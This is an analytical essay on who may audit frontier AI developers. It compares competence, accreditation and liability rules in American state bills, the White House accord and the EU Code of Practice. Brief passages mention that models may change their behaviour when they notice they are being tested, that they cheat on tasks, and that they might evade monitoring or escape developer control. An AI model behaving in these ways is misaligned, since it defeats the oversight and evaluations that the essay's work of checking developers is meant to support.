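# Who may audit frontier AI developers: qualification, accreditation and liability of auditors

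## What an audit of a frontier AI developer is, and who does this work now

An audit of a frontier AI developer is a check by an outside person or firm on whether the company controls the dangers of its most powerful models as its own policy or the law requires. The American state laws on the subject apply to the few large frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most compute-intensive AI models and earn more than a legal threshold, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The dangers are catastrophic ones, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that breaks into computer systems on its own. These developers usually publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess such risks and what they will do to limit them, and which is the most obvious document to audit them against.

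An audit involves three parties. The developer opens its records, staff or models to inspection, and usually pays for the audit. The auditor inspects them and reports a conclusion. The third party is everyone who relies on the report, including directors, customers, regulators, insurers, and members of the public who will never see the company's records. Financial audits have the same structure, and the reasoning behind them also applies to AI audits. According to a National Law Review commentary on AI audits, managers should not be the only people who decide whether their own controls work.

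Nobody has settled what an AI audit contains, whereas accountants have had generations to do so for financial audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term for the work of outsiders who assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. The press often treats those verbs as synonyms. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, for instance, describes evaluators as the people who audit AI systems. But auditing and evaluating are worth distinguishing. An auditor checks a developer's controls or its compliance against stated requirements, while an evaluator tests what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold.

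### Four services that people call an audit

A hypothetical developer released three models last year. In its framework, the company promises that before any release, staff will test whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It also promises to hold back any model that scores above 50 percent on that test until its filters stop at least 99 percent of dangerous requests.

An evaluator who tested the third model might report that it answered 61 percent of the questions correctly and that the filters stopped 388 of 400 dangerous requests (97 percent). These findings apply to one model, tested on one set of questions under whatever access the company allowed, and do not assess the company itself.

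People who test AI models are concerned about how far such a finding applies beyond the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to generalize results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, added that results get noisier as testers move from a single model to a system, and then to several AI agents working together. Models have also become better at noticing when they are being tested, and may change their behavior in response. Still, Mallen thinks the tests have produced fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat on a task, they are not doing so in pursuit of some long-term goal. Readers need to know the conditions of a test to interpret its result.

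A compliance auditor would check the company's files for proof that it kept the promises in its framework. If the files show weapons tests dated before release for two models and six days after release for a third, the auditor would report one breach in three releases. For the filters, the auditor might find the company's record of 99.2 percent, check that the record is genuine, and count that promise as kept. The evaluator got 97 percent. Both figures can be right, since the company and the evaluator may have used different sets of dangerous requests, and the framework in this example didn't specify which set to use.

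A certification body audits organisations against a published standard and issues certificates. For AI the usual standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers a company's management system, including who is responsible for risk, how staff assess it, and how they find and correct faults. The certificate would state that the developer's system for building models at certain sites meets the standard. The certifier might record the late test as a fault that the company has committed to fixing, and the certificate could remain valid.

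The last of the four is an assurance opinion, a practitioner's signed conclusion, under professional standards, on whether something meets stated criteria. For an AI developer, it might read, "Except for the late test of the third model, the company kept the testing commitments in its framework, in all material respects, during the year." The opinion covers the same subject as a compliance audit and may rest on the same evidence. It adds professional rules on when the practitioner may take the job, how much evidence the conclusion needs (there are two levels of confidence, reasonable and limited) and how the conclusion is worded. It also adds a signature that other people may claim to have relied on.

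So the same company could, in the same year, have a worrying test score, a record of one broken promise, a valid certificate and an opinion with one exception. A press release could mention only the certificate and still be accurate. None of the four services, as described, settles whether 50 percent was a sensible threshold, which matters because the developer usually sets it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that California's transparency law leaves frontier companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the claims. An audit against a framework that the developer wrote can show that the developer followed it, but judging whether the framework is good enough requires someone with the standing and expertise to criticise it.

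### Who offers these services

Small specialist organisations, many of them nonprofits, carry out model testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the best known, says in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. SecureBio tests what models know about biology, and Palisade Research studies the capabilities of AI systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that lobbies for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

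Outside evaluators work fast, and mostly on terms the developers set. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade said that outside evaluators commonly hear of a release only 10 to 14 days ahead. A report produced under these conditions may be honest and still cover only a fraction of what the evaluators wanted to examine.

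Commercial firms do some of the same work. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting company Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. NPR called this the first embedded partnership of its kind and noted that Accenture has a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies.

A different group of firms does certification and security assessment. These firms started by checking cloud providers and payment systems and have now moved into AI. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance services. Its staff know how to sample records, interview managers and document failures to meet a standard. These skills can also be used to check whether a developer follows its own procedures, but testing whether a model can design a pathogen requires different expertise.

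Assurance opinions are a core business of accounting firms. EY, one of the four largest, has already written for the boards of AI companies. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) discusses how directors can oversee AI more actively. Advising a board exposes a firm to much less liability than signing an opinion on whether the company's controls work.

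No type of organisation on this list is obviously equipped for all four jobs. The evaluators understand the models, but few have issued an opinion under professional standards. The accountants and certifiers have that kind of experience but generally understand the models less well.

### Registration, licence and accreditation

Governments have three main ways of marking out who may do such work, and the words are easy to mix up.

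Registration is entry on an official list. The applicant usually discloses some facts about itself, either by choice or because it has to, but nobody tests its skill.

A licence is official permission to do the work. The authority grants it after a test of fitness and can withdraw it, as most countries do with doctors. A licence works mainly through the threat of withdrawal, because that threat also applies to auditors who were competent when they applied but later became careless.

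In accreditation, a recognised body examines a certifier, an inspector or a laboratory and formally finds it competent for a defined scope. Checking that scope is important. A medical laboratory may be accredited for blood chemistry but not for genetic tests. Similarly, a firm accredited to certify AI management systems has shown that it can do that, but not that it can test a model for hacking skill.

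Qualification, accreditation and liability all concern the auditor. Licensing the models themselves is a separate dispute, though the two are easily confused in political debate. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up voluntary government access to new frontier models, expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing of models, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported. A rule that only qualified people may audit developers would not change that position.

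### The law up to December 2026

| Date | Place | Event | Outside audit or evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models | The bill would have required yearly third-party audits |
| July 2025 | European Union | Experts publish the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary route to compliance with the AI Act | Signatories undertake to use outside evaluators, with exceptions |
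| September 2025 | California | Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law | No mandate |
| December 2025 | New York | Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act, a similar law | No mandate |
| 2026 | Illinois | The state adopts its own frontier AI law | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| September 2026 | California | Newsom signs two laws on AI auditors | Standards for "independent verification organizations" and a registry |
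| 29 September 2026 | United States | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary pledge to use an external auditor or evaluator |
| 3 December 2026 | United States | Federal officials and the signatories agree dates | Voluntary; auditor due by 31 December 2026 |

Illinois created demand for audits before there was a settled profession to supply them. California did more to supply auditors. The second law creates a list of independent verification organizations (IVOs), AI auditors that the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Newsom also asked experts to advise by November 2026 on two questions the laws left open: whether the most powerful developers should have to accept evaluators inside the company, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

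Congress has not passed a law on the matter. The main candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set national standards for independent audits, among other duties, and scale them to the size of the developer. Preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law, is the awkward part for the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, circulated an outline that would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but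 no bill text had appeared a week later.

Another bill, Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. Gottheimer accepts that outside testers help developers, but he told a Washington audience that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk. His concern about clearances is hard to dismiss for weapons-related tests, but it matters much less for checking whether a company followed its own release procedure.

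The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to push for frontier safety bills and finds support in both parties. It considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican is president.

### The White House accord

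On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces the accord's main terms. Each company commits to four layers of control: internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment; an internal team that checks whether those controls work; an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that checks the same thing; and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

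The third layer lets a company choose which kind of service to hire. It covers whether controls operate as intended, which is the kind of question compliance auditors and accountants examine. But the words "or evaluator" allow the company to hire a model-testing group instead, and that group would produce a very different report. The intention is also the company's own, so an auditor needs something firmer to measure against. For that, the accord relies on standards that the signatories are to work out among themselves at regular meetings. Crowell & Moring warned in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

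The framework does not address the auditor's fitness for the work. The National Law Review notes that it names no auditor, sets no qualifications or test of independence, prescribes no method, and requires neither publication of the results nor government approval of the choice of auditor. The Review calls these gaps understandable in a short voluntary document but also the framework's principal weakness, which seems fair. Auditors were quick to object. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, asked who audits the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another practitioner called for rules, arguing that without them careful auditors lose work to careless ones. Both writers stand to gain from rules that favour established assessors, but the argument about losing work still holds, because a developer free to choose any auditor can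 choose the least demanding one.

The administration has since added dates. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The task force adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Semafor, 2026). On 3 December its members met the signatories, and the White House announced what they had agreed, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by the same day.

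Oddly, each company engages its auditor a month before the deadline for the standards that its controls must meet. The White House statement also describes the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", which is closer to an evaluator's work than the accord's phrase about controls. This may just be loose drafting, but a company could fulfill its promise by hiring either a testing group, if it took the statement literally, or an accounting firm, if it followed the accord's text.

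## Writing a competence requirement: the American bills and laws

The White House accord sets no standard of skill for auditors, but state legislators have tried to write one into law. A workable requirement has to specify what an auditor must know, whether the firm or the people it sends must know it, which auditing standards they must follow, and who rejects unqualified auditors. California, New York and Illinois have each drafted a requirement, and all three left at least one of these points open.

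### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed as SB 1047, would have required developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2026. Its only standard for the auditor's quality was that the auditor conduct audits "consistent with best practices for auditors", which concerns how auditors work. The bill did not require the firm, its staff or its contractors to know anything about AI.

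This is odd, given what the auditor had to judge. The audit covered compliance with the bill's main section, which required a developer to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. The developer also had to protect its models against skilled and well-funded attackers, and be able to shut them all down promptly. An auditor who reported full compliance would in effect have been vouching that the remaining risk was reasonable, and that is one of the hardest judgments in the field.

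The bill left the detail to regulators. The state's Government Operations Agency was to issue binding rules by January 2027, and every year after that, to ensure the audits' "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness". A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the rules. Its members were to include an expert in AI safety, an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

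The agency could probably have used this power to set a test of skill, since an audit by people who don't understand the models is unlikely to be effective. But it had no duty to do so. Neither the agency nor the board would have approved individual auditors, so the developer would still have chosen its own. Audits were to begin in January 2026, so the first could have taken place before any rules existed.

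The bill also mistakenly required auditors to follow the rules issued under subdivision (d) of the relevant section, which deals with how much computing power brings a model under the law. The audit rules are in subdivision (e). A reference in the clause on penalties for auditors is also off by one, so I suspect somebody inserted a paragraph late and didn't update the cross-references.

A court would probably have disregarded both mistakes, but they show the risk of setting out the content of a competence requirement in rules that the statute only refers to.

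### New York's lost clause and its proposed replacement

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Assembly member Alex Bores introduced on 5 March 2025 would have required yearly independent audits of large developers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The developer would have kept the full report and sent a redacted version to the attorney general.

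The audit clause was removed within about three months. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the removal to an amendment made before the final negotiations. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the second amended print, which the legislature passed on 12 June 2025 and which has no audit clause. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported that the bill required third-party audits, but by then it no longer did. One phrase remains in a definition, which says the developer's safety protocol must enable "the large developer or third party" to comply with the law. This looks like a leftover, since that text gives third parties no duties.

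It is unclear why legislators dropped the audit clause. Governor Hochul's changes to the bill can't explain it, because she proposed them in December, six months after the clause was removed. She used chapter amendments, in which a New York governor signs a bill in return for negotiated changes to it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies had been pressing for a law closer to California's SB 53, which has no audit mandate, and that Hochul was looking to adopt that model. SB 53 had itself become law only in September, after the clause was gone. Hochul could have used her amendments to restore the clause, but she did not.

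The rewritten act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the first requirement "a self-described policy commitment", as opposed to an audit mandate. A LessWrong post, *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, criticizes the act for leaving third-party assessment almost entirely to the developer's discretion. That seems right about assessors' skill, since a developer could comply by describing its work with either a leading biosecurity laboratory or a friendly consultant.

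On 15 May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, the act's Senate sponsor, introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) to restore outside checks. Under the bill, a "third party verifier" would report each year on whether the developer followed its framework, where the framework is too vague to check, and whether the developer's public statements conflict with the verifier's findings.

Its competence test arrives in two stages. Until the end of 2028, a developer could choose any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From 2029 it could hire only verifiers that the state office responsible for the act had accredited. To accredit a verifier, the office would have to find "sufficient expertise amongst the personnel" it employs or contracts, covering both corporate compliance and the technical safety of frontier models. The office could also revoke its approval.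 (The bill calls this accreditation, though it is closer to a licence.)

This bill has the most complete test of the American texts compared here. The test covers the people available to do the work, requires both kinds of knowledge, and makes a public body responsible for rejecting those who fall short. The bill is weaker on method. The office must decide what a verifier's report has to contain, but the bill names no auditing standard and does not expressly require the office to set one. The office could do so under its general power to protect the quality of verification.

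### What the Illinois audit covers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law follows the template of the California and New York transparency laws and adds an audit requirement. The audit clause closely resembles the one in California's SB 1047. Both, for instance, require a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls and the signature of a lead auditor. Illinois left out SB 1047's binding audit rules and the board that would have approved them, and added a sentence on competence.

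Whether that sentence demands the right skills depends on what the auditor has to check, and law firms have described this in different ways:

- Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) has the auditor check compliance with "the Act's obligations" and assess the related internal controls. Latham & Watkins similarly refers to the act's requirements as a whole.
- Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limits the audit to "the Act's framework requirements".
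- DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as an audit of AI models.

These are short notes for clients, so they probably simplify, but read literally they describe jobs for different people. An auditor of the whole act would need to know about whistleblower protection, for example, while an auditor of models would need to test them.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it, review it every year, publish transparency reports on new models, send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and refrain from materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also limits what the developer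 may redact. The audit does not cover the duties to report critical safety incidents to the state, file a disclosure statement and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

Morrison Foerster's description is therefore the most accurate, if "framework requirements" means everything in Section 10, whose heading is "Frontier AI framework". Skadden's and Latham & Watkins's descriptions are too broad. DLA Piper's phrase is the most misleading for anyone choosing an auditor, because the act does not require the auditor to test a model.

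Section 17 lets Illinois accept compliance with a federal regime in place of its own, but only if that regime includes audits of the developer's risk assessment and its "critical safety incident reporting". Illinois's own audit leaves out incident reporting. The auditor will still see how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, since the framework must describe this, but the audit does not cover whether the developer reported an incident to the state within 72 hours, as Section 15 requires.

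Some of the work under Section 10 needs no knowledge of AI. Any careful person can check whether a developer published a changed framework within 30 days, or whether a transparency report lists the languages a model supports.

Checking whether the developer followed its framework is harder, because frameworks contain many technical promises. The hypothetical developer in the previous section met its target for filters by its own measurement but missed it by an outside evaluator's. An auditor has to understand both tests to decide whether the developer kept its promise. Auditors need similar knowledge to apply the ban on misleading statements. If a developer has announced that its model gives no real help to a weapon-maker, the auditor has to judge whether the evaluation behind that claim was sound.

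Illinois requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to ten topics but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them, so the auditor does not have to decide whether the developer's risk thresholds are sensible. SB 1047 would have required auditors to make that harder judgment, but it had no test of technical skill for them, as Illinois does.

### The Illinois competence clause, phrase by phrase

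Illinois requires an auditor to "possess demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including "experience employing or contracting with individuals" who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor must also work in a manner "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

The word "demonstrated" in "demonstrated competence" suggests that an auditor needs a record, so a promise to learn on the job should not be enough. But the act does not state to whom the auditor must demonstrate its competence, or how. Nobody will have carried out an audit under this law before 2028. The first applicants will therefore have to rely on their records in other work, such as security assessments, financial audits or model testing, and the clause gives no basis for choosing between them.

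On the better reading, the word "including" makes experience with safety experts only one part of competence, so a firm that has hired many of them but doesn't know how to run an audit should fail. However, the act doesn't describe the other parts, so a developer could treat this one as the whole test.

Read literally, the phrase "experience employing or contracting with" requires only that the firm has hired experts before, with no minimum number or length of time. A firm that hired two safety researchers in 2027 for another project, and lost both before its first audit began, would meet this requirement, while an independent researcher who has tested models for ten years but never hired anybody would not. A court might well read the words broadly enough to include her, or as requiring experts on the audit itself, but an official drafting a similar clause shouldn't rely on that.

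The law is less strict than Morrison Foerster's summary, which says the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. The auditor must attach a list of the personnel involved in the audit, so a reader could look them up, but need not give their qualifications or state who did the technical work.

The act does not define "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models", although it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. No degree or examination certifies this expertise. Few people outside the developers have worked closely with models of this size, and many of those who have are former employees of a developer or depend on one for access, which raises questions about their independence.

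American accountants use "**generally accepted auditing standards**" to mean a particular body of rules, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants maintains for audits of financial statements. They normally use a separate set, the attestation standards, when they report on other subjects, such as compliance with a law.

The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" works well in its usual setting, financial auditing. A single sentence of the New York racing law in Justia's *Yearly Audit* (2022) requires the company that runs the state's racing franchise to have its financial statements audited in accordance with those standards, by a certified public accountant whom a state oversight board has approved.

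Illinois borrowed only the name of the accounting rules. If the phrase has its accounting meaning, it points auditors to rules for a different kind of audit and probably excludes everyone except accountants. If it has its ordinary meaning, it refers to whatever standards auditors of frontier AI developers generally accept, and none exist yet. The requirement is then circular, because auditors must follow a consensus that their own work has yet to create. The looser "consistent with", the addition of "best practices" and the absence of any mention of accountants in the clause all favour the ordinary meaning.

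Other drafters have used similar wording. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, an analysis of an earlier version of the state's registry law, describes a duty on AI auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices" appropriate to the system. This wording can gain a definite meaning once a profession has established such practices, but in the first few years it mostly allows each auditor to cite its own habits.

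### Who decides whether an Illinois auditor is fit

In practice, the developer will decide whether an auditor is competent. The act does not require a public body to approve auditors, keep a list of them or write rules on their qualifications. The developer selects a firm, which states that it is competent and then carries out the audit.

The auditor may be the next to judge whether it is competent. Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10, and read literally, that includes the section's requirement to hire a competent auditor. Few auditors are likely to report that the developer failed to meet that requirement.

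The state can enforce the competence requirement only after the fact. A developer that fails to have an audit performed "as required by subsection (d)" faces a civil penalty, and the attorney general could argue that an audit by an unqualified firm doesn't count. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and the act creates no private right to sue. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, which by definition exceeds $500 million.

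The attorney general would also have limited evidence. The developer sends the state a redacted copy of the report, and its redactions to protect trade secrets or security may remove more than an investigator would like. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the unredacted report on request, and the pending S. 10373 would do the same for New York's. An Illinois official can at least read the auditor's description of its method and its procedures for handling conflicts of interest, both of which the report must include, and a weak method may be the best available sign of a weak auditor.

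By that time the audit is over. Even if the attorney general won, the result would be a fine and a precedent, and nobody could rely on that year's audit. The act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, though the developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it.

### Three applicants

Suppose that three organisations want to audit the same developer, and that none of them has financial ties to it.

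The first is an accounting firm that has long audited companies and reported on their controls. Six months ago it contracted two researchers who used to test whether AI models could help people make biological weapons. The second is a nonprofit evaluator with 25 researchers who have tested a dozen frontier models, but it has never reported on a company's compliance. The third is a certification body that has issued 60 certificates for AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Its auditors know how to inspect a company, but it has never employed or contracted a specialist in frontier model safety.

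| Wording | Accounting firm | Nonprofit evaluator | Certification body |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, before any state audit rules | Passes, even without the researchers | Doubtful, as it has no audit practice | Passes |
| RAISE Act, as rewritten | No test | No test | No test |
| S. 10373, until the end of 2028 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| S. 10373, from 2029 | Passes if the state finds two researchers sufficient | Fails until it brings in compliance experts | Fails until it brings in safety experts |
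| Illinois, if "auditing standards" has its ordinary meaning | Passes | Arguable: it has the experts but no audit record | Fails until it has worked with safety experts |
| Illinois, if the phrase has its accounting meaning | Passes, under rules meant for financial statements | Probably fails | Fails |

The accounting firm does well under all of these bills and laws, which is a little worrying. Illinois defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The firm's two researchers know about biological weapons, but they may be unable to tell whether the developer's cyber tests were sound or whether its monitoring would detect a model that was trying to evade it. Only the New York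 bill has anyone check whether two researchers are enough.

The evaluator's case is the hardest to decide. Its staff have the expertise that the Illinois clause describes, and they could spot a badly designed test that an accountant would accept. But the law requires competence "to perform the audit", and much of this audit is tracing decisions through company records and assessing internal controls. The evaluator's lawyers would reply that no applicant has ever performed this audit, so a lack of experience can't disqualify only their client. That argument is fair for the technical work but weaker for the work on records and controls, because the accounting firm and the certification body both have long experience of very similar work.

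The certification body fails the Illinois test today. If it signed a three-month contract with two safety researchers, it could claim to have "experience contracting" with experts, and the act sets no minimum that would disprove the claim. The same contract might also satisfy the New York bill, but the certification body would first have to convince the state office that those researchers were sufficient for the work.

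Without its regulations, SB 1047 favours the wrong organisations. It readily admits the two that are used to auditing but raises doubts about the only one that has tested a frontier model, even though the bill's auditors faced the hardest technical question. California's regulators might have corrected this, but not necessarily before the first audits.

### The case for flexible wording

Legislators had reasons to be vague. Independent evaluation is still a small field, and few of its organisations have done compliance work. If Illinois had demanded five years' experience of auditing frontier developers, nobody would qualify in 2028 and no large developer could comply with the law. Detailed requirements would also become outdated quickly. A list of required skills from 2023 might have left out the ability to judge whether a model detects that it is being tested.

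Flexible wording also keeps the market open. If the law admitted only certified public accountants, it would limit the work to firms that mostly lack the technical knowledge. Illinois counts contractors as well as employees, which makes it easier for an accounting firm to bring in researchers or for an evaluator to bring in auditors.

An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, was vaguer about competence. According to *LawAI Research Notes II*, it called for "reputable" third-party reviews, while Michigan's HB 4668 called for audits with relevant technical expertise. Reputation is a poor substitute for skill in a field this young, because an organisation can become well known without having done the kind of work the law requires.

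These are good arguments for keeping the detailed test out of the statute, but they don't justify leaving it to the developer, which has an obvious interest in an undemanding auditor. Both SB 1047 and S. 10373 combined broad statutory language with a public body that had to fill in the detail and revisit it every year. The New York bill also gave the market until 2029 to develop before the state began turning verifiers away. Illinois adopted the broad language alone. Its emergency management agency will report to legislators every year from January 2029 and can recommend changes to the act, but tightening the requirement this way would be slow and need a new vote. A federal law with stricter audit requirements could tighten it sooner, if Congress passed one and the agency accepted it under Section 17.

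Illinois could also fix much of the clause without making it rigid. It could require the members of the audit team to have, between them, experience in compliance auditing and technical knowledge of each catastrophic risk the framework covers. An auditor could then no longer qualify on the expertise of a former employee, and an independent researcher who has never hired anyone could take part by joining a team with auditing experience. The auditor could publish each person's relevant experience alongside the list of names it already has to provide. The developer could notify the state of its choice of auditor 60 days before work begins, and the agency could object.

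The last change would cost the most, because the agency would need staff who can tell a good auditor from a bad one, and it would be recruiting from the same small pool as the auditors and the developers. The act already lets the agency charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering it, so Illinois would at least have a way to pay these staff.

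## Choosing a qualified outside evaluator under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's skill standard for evaluators, who test the model, is more specific about what they must know than Illinois's standard for auditors, who check the company. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable general-purpose models, whose misuse or failure could cause harm across the EU.

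Signing the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the Act. The underlying rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

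### What the evaluator must bring

Under the Code, an "adequately qualified" outside evaluator needs domain expertise, evaluation skill, information security and, in some cases, a confidentiality agreement.

An evaluator must have "significant" domain expertise in the risk being tested. Every signatory must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Few people know both virology and hacking, so a developer will often need several evaluators, or one organisation with several specialities.

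The evaluator must also be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations". A virologist who has never tested a model therefore does not meet this requirement, but a team of virologists and model testers should.

The evaluator must have appropriate information security protocols, both internally and for its dealings with outsiders. The Code does not name a standard or certificate that would prove this. The confidentiality condition applies only to evaluators who need commercially confidential information, and they can meet it by signing an agreement.

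Individuals as well as organisations can qualify. An independent researcher who might fail the Illinois test because she has never hired anybody could work under the Code if her security were good enough and she were also independent of the developer.

The Code doesn't define "significant" expertise. The best guide is its requirement for the teams that run a developer's own evaluations, which must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. Samwald and colleagues list three kinds of evidence for this:

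- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience;
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

Any one of these qualifications is enough, and the list is only indicative. Outside evaluators test under the same appendix, so a developer could reasonably apply the list to them too. But the list is undemanding, because three years in cybersecurity would count even if the person had never tested a model.

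Internal teams and outside evaluators are both entitled to adequate access, information, computing power and time. Access can include the model's internal workings and a version with most of its safeguards removed. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

The AI Office has begun to work out what the qualifications mean in practice. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring outside evaluators on qualification and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office published a report on the workshop on 21 October, and its views may still change. For now, the developer chooses the evaluator and explains the choice in its Model Report, the document the developer gives the AI Office on each model.

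### When a developer needs one

A developer must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market, and outside evaluators must take part. It must repeat the assessment if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, it must also repeat the assessment every six months, with some exceptions. It can reuse any earlier work that is still valid.

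The Act is harder to apply to models that a developer keeps in-house. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless the model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market.

The Code has two exceptions to the duty to use outside evaluators. Under one, a developer doesn't need them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. The new model must raise no materially different danger, score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from a negligible margin or a harmless increase), and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or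 have completed the full assessment. This exception suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but a new flagship will rarely qualify.

The other exception applies when a developer fails to find and appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify its use of the exception in the Model Report.

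### A search that fails

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in the EU on 6 April 2027 and needs an outside evaluator for cyberattack risk. Its calendar might look like this:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer opens a public call and contacts the evaluators it already knows |
| 5 February | The call closes after 20 business days |
| 8–19 February | The developer checks the applicants and negotiates contracts |
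| 22 February–19 March | The evaluator tests the model for 20 business days |
| 22 March–5 April | The developer considers the results and decides whether to release |
| 6 April | The developer releases the model and sends the AI Office its Model Report |

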